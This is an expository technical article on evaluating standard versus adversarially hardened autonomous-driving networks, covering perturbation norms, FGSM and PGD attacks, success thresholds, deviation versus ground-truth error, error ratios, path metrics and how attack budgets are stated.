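# Comparing standard and adversarially hardened driving models: metrics, attack budgets and test duration

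## Driving models, adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

A driving model is a neural network that turns images from a car's cameras into a steering angle or a planned path. As with most image networks, someone who knows the network can make its output badly wrong by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which exposes the network to these perturbations while it learns and produces a hardened model. The baseline is the same kind of model after standard training. A comparison of the two should show which one drives better under which attack, and how much hardening worsens driving when there is no attack, which is nearly all of the time.

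Comparing a standard driving model with an adversarially hardened one takes four measurements, because each model needs one run without an attack (a clean run) and one with it. Without the clean runs, a hardened model that drives badly everywhere can still look like a success. The standard model's attacked run is needed to tell whether the attack was a threat to begin with.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, tested standard and hardened versions of an NVIDIA-designed steering network on both clean and attacked images. They scaled steering from −1 to 1 and hardened the network by retraining it on data that included adversarial images. The clean column below gives the root mean square error against the human driver's steering. The attacked column gives the share of images on which a gradient-based attack shifted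 the output by more than 0.3.

| | Clean: error against the human driver | Attacked: share of images shifted by more than 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1055 | 31.8% |
| Hardened model | 0.1119 | 12.0% |

On these figures, hardening removed more than half of the successful attacks and raised clean error by 6%, though the same retraining slightly lowered clean error on two other networks. But the attack results in a four-cell table apply only to the attack used. Deng and colleagues also ran a second attack, which searches for the perturbation by numerical optimization. It succeeded on 99.3% of images against the baseline and 98.8% against the same hardened model, so the benefit almost disappeared. The hardened model had trained on images from the first attack but not the second, though even retraining on the second attack's images lowered that attack's success rate only to 90.3%.

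### From steering angles to driving agents

The simplest driving model maps one camera image to one number. The usual example is NVIDIA's DAVE-2, a nine-layer network with about 250,000 parameters, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016). The team recorded about 72 hours of human driving and adjusted the weights to minimize the mean squared difference between the network's output and the driver's steering. They wrote steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r is infinite on a straight road. A network trained only on good driving cannot recover from mistakes and slowly drifts off the road, so they added images shifted and rotated as if the car had strayed, and paired each with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds.

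Later attack studies often use a copy of this network, but copies that share its name differ in size. The version Deng and colleagues tested has 6.3 million parameters. The one Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) attacked in *Adversarial Driving* has about 2.9 million, nearly all in the first fully connected layer, whose size grows with the input image.

By 2020 NVIDIA had stopped using the steering angle as its network's output. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) give two reasons in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*. The same angle produces different paths depending on the vehicle and the road's surface and slope, and the current angle gives no information about where the car will go next. Their newer network, PilotNet, outputs a trajectory, and a separate controller steers the car along it. Each training label is a set of 100 points, one metre apart, along the centre of the lane.

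*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model with about 380 million parameters. The adapted model outputs eight future poses covering four seconds, plus an estimate of the vehicle ahead. Every tenth of a second, a rule-based layer takes the shape of the planned path and calculates its own speed along it, with limits for curves and the vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues sent the raw plan directly to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes, because the controller steered instead whenever the plan required more braking than the car had.

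A driving agent is the model together with whatever turns its output into motion. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent as a function that maps the input from all its sensors, such as cameras, lidar, radar and satellite positioning, to three numbers for steering, throttle and brake.

An attack can fool a driving model without much effect on how the agent drives. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed adversarial patches in the streets of CARLA, an urban driving simulator, to try to steer two publicly available agents, TCP and NEAT, off course. The patches bent the planned paths, but the steering commands hardly changed, because both agents contain a rule that discards the planned path when it points too far from the next GPS target and steers toward the target instead. With the rule switched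 off, TCP left its lane but NEAT still didn't, probably because of its controller. In agents like these, a hardened network could score far better than the baseline when tested in isolation, yet make no difference to the driving.

### Perturbations and attackers

Write $x$ for the input image, as a list of pixel values, $f$ for the model and $y^*$ for the correct output, which in practice often means what the human driver did. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, and the model outputs $f(x+\delta)$ in place of $f(x)$. The attack budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$, and there are two common ways to measure that size:

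$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget lets the attacker alter a few pixels substantially or all of them slightly.

The two give very different numbers for the same perturbation. A colour image of 160 by 320 pixels has 153,600 values. Shift each by one grey level out of 255, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1, and the L-infinity norm is 0.004 while the L2 norm is about 1.5. Wu and colleagues state their limit as an L2 norm of 0.03, or 8/255, yet their main attack moves every pixel value by the same amount, and a shift of 8/255 everywhere has an L2 norm of about 12. Their figure makes sense only as an L-infinity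 limit. (Which budget is realistic is a separate and harder matter.)

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has no such access. Papers differ on whether a black-box attacker can query the model. Wu and colleagues allow it, but Sahu and colleagues don't, so their attacker has to prepare perturbations on a substitute network and rely on them transferring to the target. They often fail to transfer. In Deng and colleagues' tests, four of the five attacks succeeded about 98% of the time with white-box access, but the attacks that could be transferred to another network succeeded about 4% of the time on average. One pairing of networks still reached 30%, so a particular model may be much more vulnerable than the average suggests. Wong and colleagues gave their attacker white-box access to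 the model but no access to the controller or the rules, which is why the GPS rule could defeat an otherwise well-made patch.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, finds a perturbation in one step. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes a loss $L$, for instance the squared error $(f(x)-y^*)^2$. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of that loss with respect to each pixel, where ordinary training would take it with respect to each weight. Only the sign of each entry matters: it gives the direction in which moving that pixel raises the loss. Every pixel moves that way by the full budget:

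$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y^*)\big).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity budget could increase it more. The linear case also explains why invisible changes have such large effects. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the output of a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$ moves by $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity norm stays at $\varepsilon$. For example, if a model has 153,600 inputs, every weight has size 0.001, and each pixel shifts by one grey level, the output moves by 0.60 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move it by 0.0015.

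Wu and colleagues measured a gap of the same order on their network, even though real networks are not linear. At $\varepsilon=1$, FGSM moved the steering by 0.478 on average, and random noise of equal size moved it by 0.002.

An attacker who perturbs images while the car is moving does not have $y^*$. Wu and colleagues therefore use the model's output as the loss, with a plus sign to push the car right and a minus sign to push it left. Because the model has a single output, the gradient of any loss on $f(x)$ is a multiple of the gradient of $f$, by the chain rule. FGSM can therefore produce only two perturbations for a given image, one for each direction.

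Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the budget. The attacker moves every pixel by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a pixel has now strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit, which is the projection $\Pi$. Then the cycle repeats from the new point:

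$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y^*))\big).$$

Repeated steps make the attack stronger because the gradient can change within a short distance of the clean image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' hardened classifier labelled 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty, all at the same budget. Iterative FGSM, a simpler method, takes $k$ steps of size $\varepsilon/k$ from the clean image, so it cannot exceed the budget. None of these methods is certain to find the worst perturbation, so the damage they do is a lower bound on the damage that is possible.

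### When an attack on steering succeeds

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, for example from dog to cat. Steering is a regression output, a number on a continuous scale, and almost any change to the input alters it at least slightly. If any change in output counted as success, nearly every perturbation would succeed, including random noise. Wu and colleagues give the example of a steering output that moves from 1.00 to 0.99, which would probably have no noticeable effect on the car.

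One option is to drop the yes-or-no verdict on whether an attack succeeded. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no natural margins and defines the adversarial example as the point within the budget that changes the output most. Most driving studies, however, report a success rate, so they set a threshold. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) maximize $|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|$ and count an attack as successful when the difference exceeds a preset value. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) likewise requires a minimum deviation. Zhang and colleagues also show an imperceptible perturbation that changed a steering angle from 0.1° to 21°, which would count as a success under any sensible threshold.

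In many cases, whether an attack counts as successful depends on the threshold chosen for the change in steering output. Deng and colleagues illustrate five attacks on a single road image, which change the steering output by 0.07, 0.31, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.72. Four of the attacks succeed at their threshold of 0.3, but all five would succeed at 0.05 and only one at 0.6. They chose 0.3 because a path drawn with that deviation clearly turns the wrong way, but they say the threshold should vary with the application.

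Wu and colleagues instead propose that a successful attack should move the output more than random noise of the same size does. This is a sensible check that the gradient contributes to the attack, but it is far too weak as a definition of success. Noise at $\varepsilon=1$ moved their model's steering by 0.002, so the shift from 1.00 to 0.99 that they dismiss would count as a success.

### Training against the attack

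Standard training picks the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, minimizes the average of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. In practice the developer takes a batch of images, runs FGSM or PGD against the current weights, and makes an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images. The next batch needs fresh perturbations, because the weights have changed. Goodfellow and colleagues used a mixture, with half the loss from clean images and half from FGSM images, and on handwritten digits this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size was nearly useless: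 the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%. (Driving research also uses "adversarial training" for something else, as in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), where a driving policy trains on hostile traffic scenarios.)

The label $y^*$ stays the same when the attack changes the image, so the objective penalizes distance from the correct steering rather than from the model's own clean output. One variant, TRADES, replaces $y^*$ with the clean output and adds the ordinary clean loss.

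Mądry and colleagues note that the objective provides a guarantee. If the worst loss within the budget is small at a given image, no perturbation within that budget can cause a large error there. However, training never computes the true maximum loss. It uses the perturbations that FGSM or PGD finds, and a network can learn to resist only those. The classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets resisted FGSM perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. The guarantee also covers only the chosen norm and budget, so it doesn't apply to a patch on the road or a slightly larger perturbation.

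Adversarial training may also fail to make the worst-case loss small. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict the same class for every image, which makes them immune to perturbations but useless as classifiers. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) conclude that adversarial training empirically improves resistance to common attacks but does not ensure robustness. It does not ensure good driving on clean inputs either. In their driving simulator, the models hardened with the larger budgets could not stay on the road safely even without an attack.

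### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the model on recorded data, so the model's output does not move the vehicle. Even if the model steers wrongly at one frame, the next frame is still the one that the human driver's car recorded.

In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves a real or simulated vehicle and so determines the model's next input. Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator for DAVE-2 that did this with recorded video. It warped each frame to match where the network's steering had put the car, so an error at one frame carried over into the next.

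## Steering deviation and error against ground truth

Deng and colleagues measured clean error as the difference between a network's steering and the human driver's, but they measured an attack's effect as the change from the network's own clean output. A hardened model can therefore score better than a standard model on one measure and worse on the other.

Steering deviation is how far the attack moves the output. Ground-truth error is how far the output ends up from the correct angle. Write $D$ for the deviation, $E$ for the ground-truth error under attack and $C$ for the ground-truth error on the clean image:

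$$D=|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|,\qquad E=|f(x+\delta)-y^*|,\qquad C=|f(x)-y^*|.$$

The three are connected, because the gap between the attacked output and the truth is the sum of two smaller gaps:

$$f(x+\delta)-y^*=\big[f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big]+\big[f(x)-y^*\big].$$

The brackets have sizes $D$ and $C$. If they have the same sign, the attack has pushed the output further from the truth and the sizes add up. If the signs differ, they partly cancel. Hence

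$$|D-C|\le E\le D+C.$$

Deviation and attacked error therefore never differ by more than the clean error. Which one a study reports hardly matters if the model steers almost perfectly without an attack, but it can matter a great deal if the model steers badly.

Suppose the correct angle is 10°, and an attacker perturbs the image for both models:

| | Clean output | Attacked output | Clean error | Deviation | Attacked error |
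|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5° | 16° | 0.5° | 5.5° | 6° |
| Hardened model | 4° | 3° | 6° | 1° | 7° |

Under attack, the hardened model has a smaller deviation than the baseline (1° against 5.5°) but a larger error (7° against 6°). Its error is already 6° without an attack, the same as the baseline's under attack. In both rows the attack pushes the output away from the correct angle, so the error under attack is the deviation plus the clean error, $E=D+C$. In this case, the hardened model has the larger error if its extra clean error (here 5.5°) exceeds its reduction in deviation (here 4.5°).

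The numbers are invented, but hardened models tend to have larger clean errors. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared hardened image classifiers with standard ones of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, and every hardened one was less accurate on clean images. The gap was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points where the architectures matched directly. In driving, the size of the gap varies widely. Hardening raised the clean error of Deng and colleagues' NVIDIA network by only 0.006, while they required a shift of 0.3 on the same scale for a successful attack. A reversal is therefore unlikely for that network. It is much more likely for models that drive badly even without an attack, like those that Lechner and colleagues hardened with large budgets.

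### A model that ignores the camera

A model can have zero steering deviation under attack and still steer badly. If a model outputs 0 for every image, no perturbation of any size can change its output, so no hardened network can have a lower deviation, yet the model drives straight on at every bend. Deng and colleagues calculated the root mean square error of such a model on their test images as 0.207, about twice the 0.091 to 0.106 of their three trained networks.

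*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) deliberately accepts this result. It treats robustness and accuracy as separate properties, and under its definition a constant classifier is always maximally robust. This is coherent as long as the robustness score isn't used to judge which model is better. Outside driving, *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) proposes separate scores for how well a model's accuracy holds up under attack and how far the attack deforms its prediction. An attack changes neither the output nor the accuracy of a constant model, so these scores still don't reveal the problem, which shows only in the size of the model's error.

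Ground-truth error penalizes the constant model, but not at every attack budget. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that if the attacker can change the input into any other input, a constant function minimizes the worst-case error against the original label. This is because an image that the attacker can replace entirely gives no reliable information about the road, so the model can do no better than always output the same safe guess. Budgets small enough to keep the changes invisible are far from that extreme.

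The constant model is still a useful comparison because its error on Deng and colleagues' data is 0.207 under any attack. A network whose attacked error is higher than that would steer better under attack if it ignored the camera and output the constant. Deng and colleagues did not report attacked error against ground truth, but the inequality also holds for root mean squares, so it gives a lower limit. Their optimization attack moved the baseline's output by more than 0.3 on 99.3% of images, which makes the root mean square deviation at least 0.299. Subtracting the clean error of 0.1055 leaves an attacked error of at least 0.19, if both figures cover the same images. The true value could be well above 0.207, but success rates alone are not enough to determine whether it is.

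### The clean output as a stand-in for the truth

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted definitions of a successful attack by what they compare the attacked output with: the model's output on the original input, the correct answer for the original input, or the correct answer for the changed input. They were writing about classifiers, but the definitions extend to any loss. In steering, the first comparison gives the deviation and the second gives the ground-truth error. The third differs from the second only if the perturbation changes how the car should steer, and an invisible perturbation doesn't.

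Deviation and error agree only if the clean output was correct. With a classifier, an evaluator can ensure this by discarding every clean image that the model misclassifies, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does in its analysis of 3,000 test images per model. In a comparison, however, this filter hides each model's clean mistakes. It can't be used for steering, because every clean output has some error.

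Wu and colleagues went ahead with the clean output as their ground truth, in what was an early measurement of how far an attack can move a steering network. They ran 800 attacks at each strength on a network trained in the Udacity driving simulator, and recorded the mean absolute deviation on a steering scale from −1 to 1. One attack computed a new perturbation for every image, and another applied a single perturbation to all of them. For comparison, they added random noise that shifted each pixel by the same amount. (The units of ε are unclear.)

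| Attack strength ε | Random noise | New perturbation for each image | One perturbation for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.145 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.478 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.733 | 0.129 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 1.490 | 0.113 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 2.447 | 0.128 |

Even at its weakest, the attack with a new perturbation for each image had five times the effect of the strongest noise. At ε = 8, its mean deviation was larger than the full width of the scale, so the network produced larger steering commands than it ever did on ordinary images.

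The argument for using the model's clean output as the reference has three premises: no human record exists for a car that is driving itself under attack, the clean output is close to what a human would have done, and if it isn't close, the model is already a threat even without an attack.

A study that uses recorded images can measure error against the human's recorded steering. Nobody has recorded what a human would do at each point of an attacked drive, and this ground truth, $y^*$, is harder to determine once the car has left the recorded path. An attacker lacks $y^*$ during the drive, but an evaluator may still be able to work it out afterwards.

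How close a model's clean output is to the ground truth varies between models and has to be measured. Zhang, Keung and colleagues report a "mean error" for their UniAda attack, but their formula gives the deviation from the model's own clean output. For CILRS, a driving model trained in the CARLA simulator, this deviation is 29.2°. The model's clean mean squared error on validation data was 0.0002 squared radians, a typical error of about 0.8°, so deviation is an excellent substitute for error in this case. For the MotionTransformer model, UniAda caused a mean deviation of 3.54°, and the clean error works out to about 2.6°. If the attacked videos were about as hard as the validation data, the attacked error could be anywhere from about 1° to 6°.

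The last premise gives an attacker good reason to leave an inaccurate model alone, but an evaluator choosing between a baseline and a hardened model needs to know whether hardening has made the model inaccurate. Deviation can't show this because it treats the model's own clean output as ground truth. In the 10° example, deviation would be measured from the hardened model's clean output of 4°, so it would leave out the clean error of 6°.

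So the substitution works for Wu and colleagues, who wanted to show that their attacks do far more than noise to one model that drives acceptably. It works equally well for ranking several strong attacks against one accurate model. It fails for comparing two models with different clean errors, because each model is then measured against a different substitute for ground truth.

### Averages, maxima and signs

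Deviation and error are defined for a single image, so a test with many images needs a way to summarize them. Four common summaries are the mean absolute error, the mean squared error, the maximum, and the signed mean, in which errors to the left and right can cancel. These summaries can lead to different conclusions even when computed on the same few frames.

In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) printed adversarial versions of two advertising signs, one for Apple and one for McDonald's, and pasted them on a roadside board. They drove past at 20 miles per hour, starting 70 feet away, and ran a version of DAVE-2 on the recorded video. They list the steering error against ground truth for each of 20 frames, and the summaries below are based on these values.

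| Sign | Signed mean | Mean absolute | Mean squared | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, original | −0.27° | 0.66° | 0.7 | 2.16° |
| Apple, adversarial | 7.22° | 7.22° | 73.9 | 13.63° |
| McDonald's, original | −0.09° | 0.69° | 0.7 | 1.49° |
| McDonald's, adversarial | −4.79° | 4.79° | 50.1 | 19.17° |

The Apple sign had a greater effect on average, but the McDonald's sign had the greatest effect in a single frame. Squaring gives the worst frames more weight, and the last of the 20 frames contributes 37% of the McDonald's sign's mean squared error. Mean squared error and maximum error can also rank models differently. In one of Kong and colleagues' digital tests, on a curve from the Udacity data, the network Cg23 had a lower mean squared error than DAVE-2 (79 against 114) but a higher maximum error (15.5° against 14.6°).

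The better summary depends on what causes the harm. A single bad frame may do little, because the next frame can correct it, whereas a modest error that persists in one direction carries the car out of its lane. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of frames, so it is comparable only between tests of the same length. A mean squared error can't exceed the square of the maximum error, which is worth checking in any published table. Some of Kong and colleagues' small entries fail this check, such as a mean squared error of 3.06 beside a maximum of 1.23, though the large ones quoted here pass.

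The inequality between deviation and error holds for the mean absolute error, the root mean square error and the maximum error, but not for the mean squared error. In the 10° example, the baseline's squared deviation and squared clean error add up to 30.5, which is less than its squared attacked error of 36.

The signed mean needs the most care because errors to the left and right can cancel. With the original McDonald's sign they almost do, giving a signed mean of −0.09° when the typical error is 0.69°. Zhang, Keung and colleagues instructed every attack to steer right, and chose a signed measure so that an attack that steered the car left would score lower. That is reasonable for grading attacks, but it understates how vulnerable the model is, since a swerve in the wrong direction is no safer. DeepManeuver, an earlier attack, averaged only 0.61° against MotionTransformer over seven videos,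 partly because it moved the steering the wrong way in two of them, by 3.1° and 4.2°. If the signs of the seven video averages are ignored, their mean is 2.75°.

Absolute values have the opposite weakness, since they don't distinguish a consistent push from scatter. The effect of the single perturbation in Wu and colleagues' table stops growing at about 0.13. They explain that a larger ε raises the output on some images and lowers it on others. The mean absolute deviation counts both as damage, even though pushes in opposite directions may have little effect on the car's path. Reporting the signed mean beside the absolute one takes no extra effort and shows whether the deviations are consistent or scattered.

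### Ratios to clean error

Many studies report how many times larger the error becomes under attack. The ratio seems fair, because each model is compared with itself. But if the attack pushes the output away from the truth,

$$\frac{E}{C}=1+\frac{D}{C},$$

so for a given deviation, the worse the model was to begin with, the better its ratio. In the 10° example the attack multiplies the baseline's error by 12 and the hardened model's by 1.17. With squared errors the factors are 144 and 1.36. The hardened model appears about a hundred times more robust, and it is still the one further from the correct angle.

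A small clean error can also make a mild attack look catastrophic when results are given as ratios. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, attacked a steering network on 100 images and reported that squared error rose by a factor of up to 69. The median factor was 2.43, and for a tenth of the images it was above 20.88. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°, which is an error of about 3°. The image with the factor of 69 must therefore have started with an error of about a third of a degree or less. The network's mean squared error on clean data was 0.03, or about 4.3°, so if all these figures use the same scale, even the worst attacked image had a smaller error than a typical clean one. The 100 images seem to have been unusually easy for the network, which inflates every ratio.

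The inequality also shows that a figure in the same study is wrong. In its illustrated example, the attack moves the predicted angle from −4.25° to −2.25°, and the squared error reportedly rises from 0.0016 to 0.05. A squared error of 0.0016 corresponds to a clean error of 1°. Since the deviation is 2°, the attacked error can be at most 3°, which gives a squared error of 0.0144. This agrees with the stated maximum of 0.014 but not with 0.05.

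*Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (Nadella, Barua and colleagues, 2022) compares a standard network with one that has added attention modules, which give more weight to relevant parts of the image. The modules lowered the clean mean squared error by 6.83%, from 0.0529 to about 0.0493, and the error under a weak FGSM attack by 6.54%, from 0.214 to 0.200. The ratio of attacked to clean error is about 4 for both networks, so they are equally good by that measure, even though the standard network has the larger error both with and without the attack.

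The ratio can still be a useful diagnostic when it is reported with the clean and attacked errors. Under FGSM, the improvement is about what the gain in clean accuracy would produce on its own, so it is weak evidence that attention makes the network harder to attack. Under PGD with the same ε, the ratio falls from 90 to about 52, and the attention modules do seem to help. Subtracting the clean error from the attacked error instead of taking their ratio does not solve the problem, because in the 10° example the differences are 5.5° and 1°, the same as the deviations.

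### What the attacker maximizes

Attacks on driving models differ in what they maximize. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* and UniAda maximize the steering deviation, while Chernikova and colleagues maximize the squared error against the true steering angle. For models that plan paths, *Off the Rails* (2026) describes the standard attack as maximizing the model's training loss, which requires the true future path, a labelled map of the scene and the positions of surrounding road users. An attacker could have all of this for recorded data but not in live traffic.

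With a single steering output, an attack can push the predicted angle in only two directions. The gradient of the squared error is $2(f(x)-y^*)\nabla_x f(x)$, so an attack on error starts by pushing the output away from the correct angle. An attack on deviation pushes in whichever direction moves the output further. At the clean image, the deviation and the gradient of its square are both zero, so FGSM applied to squared deviation has no effect. The attacker has to start from a random nearby point, as PGD can, or fix a direction in advance, as Wu and colleagues did.

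The hardened model described earlier outputs 4° when the correct angle is 10°, an error of 6°. If an attacker can push the output down to 3° or up to 6°, an attack that maximizes deviation will push it to 6°, because that changes the output by 2° rather than 1°. This improves the steering, reducing the error to 4°. An attack that maximizes error will instead push the output to 3°, raising the error to 7°. A study that attacked the baseline for error and the hardened model for deviation would report errors of 6° and 4°, and conclude that the hardened model performs better. Attacking both models for error gives 6° for the baseline and 7° for the hardened model, so the baseline performs better.

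An attack that shifts the output toward the ground truth reduces the error whenever the shift is less than twice the clean error, so the mismatch between deviation and error is worst for inaccurate models. This can happen in practice because the optimization attack that Deng and colleagues used targets the clean output plus 0.3 for every image, which always pushes the steering to the same side. If the clean output is 0.2 below the human's steering, a shift of just over 0.3 counts as a successful attack even though it roughly halves the error.

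The attacks on both models therefore need the same objective, which should match the measure in the results table. A study that reports both deviation and error should run a separate attack for each measure on both models. Otherwise, one column comes from an attack optimized for the other measure and understates the worst case by an unknown amount.

### Planned paths

When the output is a path, each measure becomes a distance between points. Let the model plan positions $p_1,\dots,p_T$ and let $s_1,\dots,s_T$ be the positions that the vehicle really went through. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

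$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t-s_t\|_2,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\|p_T-s_T\|_2.$$

ADE and FDE are both ground-truth errors. Replacing $s_t$ with the model's clean plan turns them into deviations, and the inequality still applies because it holds at every point along the path. FDE is more sensitive to a plan that bends away gradually. ADE also reflects a plan that swings out and comes back, which may not affect FDE at all.

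Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, measured both deviation and error on a test car at three intersections in Ingolstadt, without letting the models steer. The models plan 20 steps ahead from 97 numbers describing the car, the lane and nearby traffic, and the attack perturbs those numbers instead of an image. Without an attack, errors were below 0.09 metres. PGD raised ADE to between 3.2 and 3.9 metres and FDE to between 5.2 and 8.0 metres. Because the errors without an attack were so small, deviation and error are nearly equal, and the models could be compared on either.

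The ratio still misleads. At the first intersection, under PGD, the three models compare as follows (GAIL is an imitation method in which a second network judges the planned paths, and has nothing to do with hardening):

| Model | Clean ADE | Attacked ADE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.053 m | 3.24 m | 61 |
| Network trained with GAIL | 0.058 m | 3.60 m | 62 |
| Transformer | 0.066 m | 3.71 m | 56 |

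The transformer has the largest error under attack. It still has the best ratio of attacked to clean error because its clean error was about a centimetre larger. In another run at the same intersection, its clean ADE was 0.053 metres, which would have made the ratio 70 and ranked it last.

Sometimes the gap between models' error ratios is too wide for differences in clean error to explain. *STEP* (2025), a platform for testing models that predict paths in traffic, found that an attack limited to 1 metre raised one model's displacement error by about 34% and two others' more than sixfold. For the first model to be worse under attack, its clean error would have to be more than four times as large as theirs. Ruling that out requires the clean errors.

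In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) attacked models that predict where other vehicles will go. The attacker drives one of those vehicles along a slightly altered path. On recordings of American highway traffic, the attack raised the average displacement error (ADE) of GRIP++ from 7.29 to 9.24 metres and that of Trajectron++ from 2.31 to 9.64 metres. Error grew by a factor of 1.3 for GRIP++ and 4.2 for Trajectron++, but the two models are almost equally wrong under attack. The ratios differ almost entirely because GRIP++ had a much larger error before the attack.

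ADE and FDE also ignore direction. An error of 2 metres to the side can put a predicted path in the next lane, while 2 metres ahead in the same lane may make little difference. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore add four measures, for left, right, front and rear. At each step they take the vector from the true position to the predicted one and calculate how far it extends in the chosen direction, then average over the path:

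$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-s_t)^{\top}r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is a unit vector pointing, for example, to the left of the vehicle's true direction of travel. The result has a sign, so a prediction that is 0.05 metres to the left on average scores −0.05 for the right. They treat 1.85 metres, half a lane's width, as the point at which an error is likely to affect the car's decisions, and 62.2% of their attacks exceeded it. That threshold makes good sense across the lane and less along it.

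Each of the six measures has its own attack, which maximizes only that measure. The leftward and rightward results for one model therefore come from different perturbations, and both can be large and positive. A successful attack can therefore also make a prediction more accurate. On the highway data, GRIP++ placed vehicles an average of 5.30 metres too far back without an attack. The attack that pushed its predictions forward as far as possible left them 3.76 metres too far back. This deviation of about a metre and a half reduced the error against ground truth along the road by more than a quarter.

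## Attack budgets and attack strength

How far an attack pushes a model's output from the truth depends on how much the attacker may change the input, and also on how well the attacker searches among the permitted changes. The attack budget ε settles only the amount. For a given image, model and budget, some perturbation causes the largest possible error:

$$M(\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-y^*|.$$

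$M(\varepsilon)$ is a property of the model and does not depend on the attack used. An actual attack finds an error $A(\varepsilon)$ that is at most $M(\varepsilon)$ and usually smaller. The attack's strength is how close $A(\varepsilon)$ comes to $M(\varepsilon)$, and it depends on the number and size of the attack's steps, its starting points and the loss it maximizes. A low error under attack can therefore mean that the model is resistant or that the attack is weak.

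*Off the Rails* shows how a weak search can understate the collision rate possible at a given budget. Its attack, DERAIL, targets planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. Against one of these planners, GTRS-Aug, 20 PGD steps led to collisions in 50.6% of test scenes at a budget of 8/255 and in 54.4% at 32/255. Fifty steps at 8/255 led to collisions in 60.8%. Any perturbation that fits within 8/255 also fits within 32/255, so the worst-case collision rate at 32/255 is at least 60.8%, which the 20-step attack failed to reach. The step size of 2/255 is a likely cause, since a pixel needs 16 steps in the same direction to reach the edge of the larger budget.

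### Stating the budget

A value of ε means little without the norm, the scale of the pixel values, the image resolution, the processing stage at which the attacker changes the image, and the inputs the attacker may change.

Resolution matters for every norm except L-infinity. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) hardened two models that plan paths from camera images, UniAD and VAD, and tested them with an L-infinity budget of 0.2. They also calculated matching budgets for L2 and for L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Their images have 1600 by 900 pixels, or 1.44 million, so changing each pixel by 0.2 gives an L2 norm of 240 and an L1 norm of 288,000. With half as many pixels in each direction, the same visible change would have norms of 120 and 72,000. The paper swaps the two budgets, giving 288,000 for L2. A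 budget that large would not limit the attack, because even turning a black image white has an L2 norm of only 1,200 by the same count.

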